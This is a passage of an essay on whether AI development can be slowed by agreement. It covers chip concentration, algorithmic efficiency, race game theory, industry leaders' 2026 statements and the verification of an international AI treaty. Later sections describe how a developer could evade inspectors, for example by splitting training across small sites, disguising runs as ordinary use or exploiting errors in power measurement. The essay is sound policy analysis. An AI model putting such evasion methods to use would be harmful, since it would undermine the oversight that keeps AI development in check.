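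OpenAI presented the 300,000-fold growth in compute from 2012 to 2018 as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post that he revised in February 2019, Garfinkel replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion, that extremely capable systems are further away than people would otherwise think. If that much additional compute produced only the progress of those years, the next steps may be very expensive. That would be fairly good for coordination, because fewer developers could afford to take them.

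OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly the same as VGG and about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero. A control on compute would not have stopped anyone from inventing the transformer, though it could have stopped them from scaling it up.

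Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab who was not part of the alignment group, reported in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the chip industry was already highly concentrated. Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for machine learning, and AMD had the rest. Both companies relied on contract manufacturers to make their chips. TSMC in Taiwan had 59% of the contract manufacturing market in 2016, more than five times the share of its nearest rival. A single advanced factory could cost up to $20 billion. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China together had about three-quarters of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity.

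Hwang expected training to stay in a fairly small number of large data centres, because it needs so much power and computation. But he expected trained models to be used more widely, as specialised chips allowed phones and other devices to run them without connecting to a data centre. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could then avoid the cloud services that might notice and stop them. Shared principles for AI researchers would also become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology. Hwang concluded that hardware was a better target for policy than software or data, since it was "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" control.

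Hwang warned that this might not last. Researchers were working on methods that learn from fewer examples or carry knowledge from one field to another, and either could reduce the need for compute. Others were developing federated learning, in which many devices each do part of the training and share their updates. Hwang also noted that controlling access to chips might speed up this work, because developers who fear losing access have more reason to find ways to manage without them.

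Hwang's evidence supports Christiano's side of the 2016 exchange. In 2018, writing an AI program required only a development environment, but running the largest programs required chips that very few factories could make.

### The chip supply today

Few companies supply the most advanced AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a single company manufactures the large majority of them, and argues that this makes compute easier to detect, measure and withhold from particular users. The inputs are concentrated too. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making semiconductors can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan are major suppliers of the silicon wafers. Lacking a single input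 can halt production. A would-be violator would have to reproduce a good part of this network, which is more or less what Christiano meant about how large a parallel industry would have to be.

The most direct recent treatment is *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that favours preserving the option to halt AI development. The paper asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to want to. It considers an agreement that bans training above a certain amount of compute and gathers all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. This is much easier because a few large data centres already hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. New chips are easier to track than old ones because they come from a handful of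 factories, and new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

Barnett also thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China. They are the main developers of AI and the dominant powers, and each might bring in its allies. Two governments are far fewer than the potential developers of 2018, though each would still have to control the companies inside its borders. He warns that an agreement will need more countries if AI development spreads, or if more states stop aligning with either power.

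Legal sales and smuggling are both spreading AI chips, and the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters as well as their share. If the world had ten million advanced chips and governments lost track of 1%, 100,000 would be missing. He estimates that a frontier training run needs perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

He therefore wants governments to enforce export controls more strictly, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to comply with a future agreement, and encourage small customers to rent computing power in the cloud instead of buying chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues, however, that it is already too late to control production if powerful AI is close, and that if it is far off, the winners will be those who benefit most from AI, not those who control chip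 production. After a discussion with readers, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter. The distinction between chip exports and chip production makes sense, because blocking chip sales affects developers within a year or two, while blocking sales of chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect.

### Efficiency gains and open weights

Even perfect control over chips would lose its force if dangerous AI came to need fewer of them. Estimates of algorithmic progress, as Barnett reports, range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The range is so wide that it covers quite different futures. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that neither the chips nor the length of the training run change:

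| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 100 chips are enough | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Governments could probably find a hundred thousand chips, but they might miss a hundred and could not find every single chip. Barnett says that control based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough. If an agreement began today, small groups would be able to evade it after several years at the slow end of the range, or in less than two years at the fast end.

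The table assumes that progress continues at the same speed under an agreement, which is doubtful. Developers test many of their ideas in large, expensive experiments, so a ban on large training runs would probably slow the search for better methods, while better chips would speed it up. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasted more than a few months would have to limit research that makes AI more capable. He sees some hope in the small number of people able to advance the frontier, because a government could hardly recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves.

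Distributed training would also weaken control over compute. Developers could train one model on many clusters in different places, each small enough to escape monitoring. Hwang anticipated something similar with federated learning. Both leading companies and smaller groups are publishing research on distributed training. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more people.

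A trained model spreads much more easily than the hardware that produced it. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no government can retrieve every copy, and even a developer who deletes an unreleased model may be unable to prove that no copies remain. Barnett therefore argues that restraint has to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained in the first place. He considers both the release of such a model and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

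The 2016 commenter's worry about development environments was reasonable, although it applies better to using AI than to creating it. Once a capable model's weights are released, any number of people who could not have trained the model can run and modify it. An agreement among the few developers with enough compute for training can still prevent the next release, but it cannot undo earlier ones.

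How much harm these extra users could do depends on the danger. Christiano's efficiency argument concerned unsafe systems that gradually take over the world's work, which would require a violator to have enough hardware to run enormous numbers of copies. Someone with a downloaded model and a few chips can't capture much of an economy, so concentrated hardware protects against this danger even after the weights are public. It protects much less against a model that can help design a biological weapon or find a far more efficient way to train its successor, because one small cluster might be enough for either.

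## Was AI too valuable for companies and states to hold back?

If only a few organisations have enough chips to train dangerous AI, restraint still depends on whether they want to hold back. In the 2018 interview, Wiblin asked Christiano how much of the trouble came from an arms race. Christiano replied that competitive pressure was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem", but he thought "arms race" was too narrow a term for it.

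In a world with perfectly secure property, Christiano argued, someone worried about AI could retire to their own land, develop technology slowly and carefully, and ignore everybody else. This isn't possible in the real world, he said, because most resources are still unclaimed and whoever moves faster gets more of them. A country ten years ahead in technology would expand into space first and eventually hold more of the resources there. It would also claim more on Earth, even without a war.

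He then softened the claim, saying that even without competitors, most people care a lot about having nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, to get richer or to speed up technology. Without competition, he thought, the problem would be maybe a third as large.

Christiano's figure of one third was an offhand guess, and he did not say what he was measuring. If he meant the chance of catastrophe, and that chance were 15% with competition (an invented figure), an agreement that ended all rivalry would lower it to 5%. That would be a great improvement, but it would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

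### What an end to rivalry would leave

In a pure arms race, states build weapons only because other states do. A treaty they can trust lets them stop, save money and stay about as safe as before. AI, by contrast, is useful whether or not a rival has it. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Giving up a technology like that would make a country poorer even if its rivals gave it up too.

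A treaty could assure the United States and China that neither would overtake the other, but companies in both countries would still want revenue and patients would still want better drugs. Each government would have to refuse them, perhaps for years, because of a danger that many of them doubted. Developers would have little reason to skip alignment if it added little work or delay, whether they were racing a rival or just wanted the benefits sooner.

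Even people without rivals might have good reasons not to wait very long. In a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, discusses Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown is worthwhile only if it lasts at most a few years. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might greatly lengthen their lives, and some of them die in every year of delay.

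About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first years of delay would easily achieve that. He also gives great weight to future generations, who lose much less from a delay. But someone who counts only people now alive and puts the whole risk at half a percent would see no net benefit in a one-year delay, even if the rivalry ended.

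### The military motive

Christiano wrote his main posts on coordination in 2016, and most of the events that made the military motive vivid came in 2017. In April the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. In July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, when it wanted its domestic AI sector to be worth $150 billion, according to Foreign Policy (2018). In September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

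That July, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan also published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for the American intelligence community. They argued that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons and aircraft had. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites their study for the observation that a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals for control politically possible, even if most of them fail.

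During the Cold War, governments funded technologies such as the internet and GPS, which companies then took up. With AI, companies made most of the advances and governments tried to adopt them. This made the military motive for developing AI harder to separate from the commercial one, since a state that restrained its companies would also weaken its future armed forces.

Project Maven shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the project. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

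The military case for pessimism came mostly from people other than Christiano, Amodei and Steinhardt. Christiano does not seem to have cited any of these events, or Allen and Chan's study, as a reason for doubting coordination. In the 2018 interview he did imagine an agreement between the United States and China, and someone in the Chinese defence establishment wondering whether to trust an American firm. But his argument required only that developers want more wealth and influence, so it didn't depend on military interest in AI. Amodei and Steinhardt were closer to the security literature, and both co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with Allen and 23 others. That report is mainly about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI, and it doesn't argue that military rivalry makes slowing impossible.

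Some researchers thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote the paper in November 2017, two months after Putin's remark, and looked for ways to encourage cooperation by describing the rush to build powerful AI differently. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) went further, arguing that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would push everyone into deploying unsafe systems.

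Neither piece denies that competition exists. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. Whether such rhetoric can make the competition much worse depends on how each side would act if it expected the other to hold back.

### Would rivals rather slow down together?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this description may be too gloomy, and explains why with a simple race between two countries. If a country builds superintelligence first, it expects a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world it leads. If its rival gets there first, it expects a 60% chance of extinction, because it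 trusts its own safety work slightly more. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between the two countries' preferences.

These percentages are illustrative, and what a country should do also depends on how bad it would be to lose. The tables below add invented values for the outcomes. Extinction is worth 0 to each country, a world it leads is worth 100, and a shared world is worth the average of a world it leads and a world its rival leads. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

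Suppose first that each country considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction, and so gives it a value of 0:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 45, 45 | 0, 50 |
| A races | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

If country B slows, country A gets 50 by racing and 45 by slowing. If B races, A gets 25 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 25 when they could have had 45. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries will both slow only if something changes the payoffs, such as enforceable penalties.

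Now suppose that a world led by the rival is disagreeable but tolerable, with a value of 40:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B races, A should still race. But if B slows, A now does better by slowing too, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction for too little gain. Once both countries have slowed, neither has a reason to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and are each tempted to chase a hare if they think the others will leave.

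On these assumptions, mutual restraint is stable as long as each side values its rival's victory at more than about 11, or a ninth of the value of its own. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on how much each side dreads the other's victory. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather risk extinction than live under its rival, but may not be if it would only hate to lose.

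*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China are in the more hopeful position, which it calls a trust dilemma. They argue that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also give the losing state a reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and could let whoever ran it overthrow democracy at home. A winner would have to survive all three dangers, so both states should prefer that nobody race. They assume that states are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean.

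They also give an example of how a rational state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build one. It would choose differently if it were confident that China would hold back.

A doesn't have to be certain that B will slow. In the second table, A should slow if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that B will too. Talk of a race can therefore help to create one. If speeches and newspaper articles lower A's estimate from 65% to 50%, A will race even though nobody's interests or technology have changed. Carlsmith likewise argues that pessimism can be self-fulfilling if each side treats the other's defection as obvious. The prosaic researchers' own doubts could in principle have had this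 effect, though hardly anyone in government was reading Christiano's blog in 2016.

### Players who do not want to slow down

Both tables assume that the two sides agree AI is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the usual picture is wrong on this point. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. These people have no wish to slow down that an agreement would let them act on. He expected them to be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

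In the next table, A has the same beliefs as in the stag hunt, but B, which could be a country or a company, sees no risk of extinction. B loses 10 points if everyone slows down, because it has to wait for the benefits of AI.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 63, 60 | 16, 100 |
| A races | 50, 40 | 33, 70 |

Player B races whatever A does, so A races as well, and they end up with 33 and 70 points. B would refuse to exchange this outcome for mutual restraint, which would leave it 10 points worse off, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both players would accept. Better inspections wouldn't help, because B won't sign a treaty in the first place. Somebody would have to convince B that the danger is real, pay it to hold back, or force it to.

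The 10 points that B loses by waiting represent Christiano's second motive, the wish for nicer things next year. They are enough to decide B's choice because B sees no benefit in waiting. Karnofsky compared the careful developer's position to being in the wilderness with tigers, where fighting back is not defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. His argument supports competing at the frontier, which his employer does, and his wife is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in the answer. But he also said he would like AI to go slower and that government policy has to play an important role in making it safe.

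Carlsmith concedes the point about such actors, and credits Karnofsky with emphasising it. He says their presence makes the situation worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. He is still comparatively hopeful about rivalry between companies in the same country, because a government can pass a law that binds all of them, including any that don't want to slow down, while no institution has the same power over states.

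Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the prisoner's dilemma might have fitted better around 2019, when OpenAI and DeepMind were the main companies and their leaders worried more about AI than many later entrants did. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought that if everyone concerned about the risks had abandoned AI ten years earlier, they would have slowed it more than they could in 2025, though probably not by a huge amount. He added that the extra time would have been less valuable then, because safety researchers weren't doing very much with the time they had.

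In 2018 Christiano said he was very uncertain how much each of the players cared about catastrophic risk, or how far they would go to avoid it. If Wiblin is right about the leading companies, 2018 was a better time than 2025 to seek an agreement among them. But an agreement between two or three laboratories could not have stopped the companies that entered later.

### What AI companies' leaders wanted in 2026

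Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown. He would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China secretly wanted one. On a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk was among the supporters. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, had published a plan for a coordinated slowdown, and Musk reposted it with the comment "Dario is right."

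Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected the idea. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as arguing that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, at whatever pace that requires. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. They saw no need for an agreement, which puts them in the position of B in the last table. Neither complained that others would cheat on one.

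So Karnofsky was right about Zuckerberg and, judging by Musk's public statements, wrong about Musk. However, endorsing a slowdown takes little sacrifice and can even benefit a company. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and one that is ahead may like rules that preserve its lead. The statements are better evidence that these leaders would accept a joint slowdown than that they would give up much for one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that pacing would have significant downsides but be worth it, and also that progress would continue to be rapid.

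By 2026, companies were not the only ones with money at stake in AI. Roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a slowdown halved the value of those shares, the whole market would fall by a fifth. Pension funds and ordinary savers would lose money, so a government considering restraint would have to answer to many people who had given no thought to an AI race.

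That July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way of pacing development. They blamed intense competition and thought no laboratory could slow down alone. So both motives that Christiano described in 2018 were still at work, and both had far more money behind them.

### Technologies that people did hold back

Large profits do not guarantee that people will pursue a technology. Grace complained in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that the customary answer to proposals for slowing AI was "of course not", after which people avoided the subject. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected historical cases that make this answer look hasty. He described some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022):

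- States started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons.
- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never left the drawing board.
- English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
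- In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. He suspects that even this is an undercount, since technologies that nobody built leave few traces, and people tend to assume in hindsight that such technologies would never have worked.

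The reasons for stopping matter more than the number of cases. The sawmill investors made a legal mistake, and DARPA mostly changed its priorities. Maas also mentions electric cars, which were about as popular as petrol cars in America in the 1900s. He attributes their later decline to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but an early reader of his essay thought poor batteries were a much likelier explanation. None of these cases is evidence about whether people will give up something they want, and know how to build, because it endangers others.

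The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers technologies that somebody could have expected substantial value from but did not pursue because of harms that would fall on others. One example is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most of that value would go to the world at large, and no company can charge people for a cooler climate, whereas a company with a better AI model can charge for it the same week.

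Maas's cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a matching list of the dangerous and valuable technologies that people did build. Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries. A country that drops its nuclear programme gives up something valuable, but its neighbours can keep theirs. Slowing AI requires every leading developer to hold back at the same time.

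Maas himself warns against much optimism about AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI. Unlike the developer of a nuclear-powered aircraft, who has nothing to sell until the aircraft flies, an AI developer can sell each new model and spend the revenue on training the next.

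## Could restraint be checked and enforced?

A government willing to slow down if its rivals do still needs to know whether they have. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is under the same constraint. Verification provides that confidence by letting one party check that another is keeping to agreed limits. Enforcement is the action other parties take against one that breaks those limits.

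Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, explain the value of inspections with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that face the same choice year after year can keep a bargain going if each notices when the other breaks it and then stops cooperating. To use invented numbers, suppose each country gets 3 points a year while both hold back and 1 point while both race. A secret cheat gets 5 points a year until the other side finds out, after which both race for good. Let *q* be the yearly chance of catching a cheat, and let *δ* be how much a country values next year's points relative to this year's. Cheating doesn't pay if

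$$q \ge \frac{5-3}{3-1}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

An agreement can hold without perfect inspections. A country that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's will comply if its chance of getting caught cheating is at least about 11% a year. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate that absolute verification does not exist, but he still recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a whole class of missiles.

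But the calculation assumes that there is always another round in which to punish the cheat. If a secret project produced overwhelmingly powerful AI, the other parties might be unable to punish it, so inspectors would have to find it before it finished. Faster training makes that harder. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a project each month, they will catch 46% of projects that take a year, but only 14% of those that take three months.

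States have insisted on verification when they feared the consequences of secret cheating. As Harack and colleagues recount, negotiators spent decades working on verification before states accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification procedure, partly because the great powers doubted that hidden violations would seriously threaten them. Anyone who expects AI to decide the balance of power will want a treaty with verification.

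### What would an inspector have to see?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led from the RAND think tank, divide the inspector's job into four parts. The inspector has to establish that:

- the models a developer declares really came from the declared data, code and training;
- those models have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test;
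- the known data centres did no other work on the side;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. If three of them would each catch 95% of violations and the fourth only 20%, a sensible cheater faces a 20% risk of being caught.

Searching for hidden data centres resembles traditional arms control, because a very large data centre, like a missile silo, is hard to hide from satellites. Finding out what a data centre is doing is much harder. A training run produces a file, which inspectors can't weigh and sample like the material from an enrichment plant. Chips can also switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within hours, without changing how the building looks from above. Testing a company's public products would not reveal any forbidden model the company kept to itself.

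*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a cheat might hide a training run by splitting it across several sites or disguising it as ordinary use. Inspectors would like to exempt small sites, but progress in distributed training may make this hard even for sites with a few hundred chips.

Opening data centres to foreign inspectors could also expose a country's most valuable models and perhaps its military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would learn about the apparatus protecting his regime, which his enemies could then attack. A country may therefore obstruct inspectors without hiding a violation, though other countries may treat the obstruction as proof of one.

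Finally, a country can easily show that it has a powerful AI, but it can hardly show that it has none. Tracking computing power helps because chips are physical and finite, so the more of them a country can account for, the fewer it could be using to cheat. But if inspectors estimate a site's activity from its power consumption and are off by 2%, a site with a million chips could hide the work of 20,000. That is within Barnett's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier training run.

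### Could audits make cheating unprofitable?

Prosaic alignment researchers wrote very little about whether restraint could be checked and enforced, less than later summaries suggest. Verification matters far more in writing about treaties. The researchers' fullest discussion of it is a few paragraphs in an online exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai from about 2015, and those paragraphs concern regulators and companies more than rival states.

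Dai thought outsiders would struggle to tell a project that skimped on safety from one that was simply good at its work. They might notice that it was advancing faster than its resources seemed to allow, but they would have trouble ruling out other explanations, such as better researchers. People inside the project would know more, but could probably find many ways to justify what they were doing. Dai also pointed out that safety is a matter of degree. A project could nearly always be safer by using less AI or waiting longer, so a regulator would have to decide how much safety was enough.

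Christiano replied that a project that perfectly imitated a safe one would have no advantage over it. To save money, it would have to leave something out, which would make it observably different. Besides making every project pay for human oversight, regulators could carry out occasional intensive audits, use AI to oversee AI projects, or insist that human auditors stay closely involved. Enforcement could work without catching everybody, as long as it made evasion cost as much as the cheat hoped to save.

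Suppose a safe project costs $1 billion a year, and skimping on safety would save 1%, or $10 million. Forging records, keeping staff quiet and running hidden computers could easily cost more than that. If regulators catch one cheat in ten, a $100 million fine removes the expected gain. But if an unsafe system could do the same work for a tenth of the price, cheating would save $900 million, which could pay for a great deal of concealment. The fine would then have to be $9 billion, nine times the safe project's annual cost.

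Christiano's answer is convincing for small gaps and for precautions that an auditor can count. It is weaker in the case Dai cared about most, where two projects have the same design and number of overseers, but one's overseers approve riskier things. An auditor could recheck a sample of their decisions, but would need a standard for what was too risky, and Dai doubted that anybody could write one.

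### Does the nuclear comparison support the doubt?

An audit also requires an authority that can demand one. Christiano expected enforcement to be difficult at home and harder abroad. Each problem makes the other worse, because a government that can't rely on restraint abroad is reluctant to impose it at home. Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to be backing away from their more ambitious proposals for regulating AI, because neither government wanted to fall behind the other. Enforcement is also difficult because, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

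In his Arbital essay, Christiano supported his scepticism about international politics by comparing a ban on far more efficient AI to nuclear disarmament. Disarmament has a poor record. START, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each, but let each deploy 6,000. None of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers has given up its weapons.

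States have been much better at not acquiring nuclear weapons in the first place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and about 95% of the world's countries have no nuclear weapons. Of the four countries that acquired them outside the treaty, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea joined and then left.

When restraint begins determines whether the record of disarmament or of non-proliferation is the better guide to AI. Christiano's 2016 scenario is closer to disarmament because it assumed that somebody had already built prosaic AGI, so people would have to give up a technology that was working and making money. An agreement made before anybody has dangerous AI is closer to non-proliferation, and so has better prospects.

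North Korea's case is discouraging because other countries were unwilling or unable to stop its weapons program, even though verification had worked well enough to reveal it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, received intelligence about undeclared plutonium production and demanded a special inspection. North Korea eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb.

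A holdout with powerful AI could do more damage to Christiano's kind of agreement than North Korea has done to non-proliferation. Nuclear weapons made North Korea harder to attack, but they didn't help its economy overtake those of its law-abiding neighbours. Highly efficient AI could make a holdout richer every year and less vulnerable to sanctions. Unlike countries that forgo the bomb, those that forgo AI might also give up a large export industry. On the other hand, North Korea could make plutonium in its own reactor, whereas a country like it would struggle to make advanced AI chips, because so few factories can.

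Harack and colleagues offer a still gloomier reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. States gave up chemical and biological weapons, for example, while some of them kept nuclear ones. Harack and colleagues prefer a more balanced reading, because some new technologies have made governments seriously consider arrangements that were unthinkable before. But considering an arrangement is well short of adopting it, so the history gives Christiano's doubt considerable support.

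### What would a treaty contain?

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which includes a treaty text detailed enough to test these worries against. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they want nearly every country to join eventually. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did.

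**Thresholds.** The rules for a training run depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |

Under the draft, AlphaGo Zero would have needed approval because it used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in late 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 and would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 models were over the limit by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall those that anybody can download, so the draft forbids further training of old models beyond 10^23 operations.

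Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they propose limiting the computing that goes into it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Counting operations avoids Dai's problem, since an inspector doesn't have to judge whether a project is careful, but the limit forbids careful projects along with careless ones. The exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars bring the problem back, because somebody has to decide which large projects are harmless. In a 2025 talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI.

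Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared site open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

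Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hundred such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could reach 10^24 in about a week. The draft therefore also prohibits linking small clusters into larger ones and researching training methods that would work outside monitored sites.

At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the work to check the operator's description of it. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than in ordinary use, so slow connections would let a company keep serving customers but make training a large model impractical. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

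The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

A country that suspected a violation could request a "challenge inspection" of any site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours but would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

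This procedure has a serious weakness because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council, and those two countries are its only founding members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence services would continue to investigate independently, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter the site.

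Members of the treaty could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, confiscation of chips or sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips by force or bomb a data centre, and other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the treaty depends most on the United States and China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons if their data centres were bombed.

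### Which gaps do the treaty's drafters admit?

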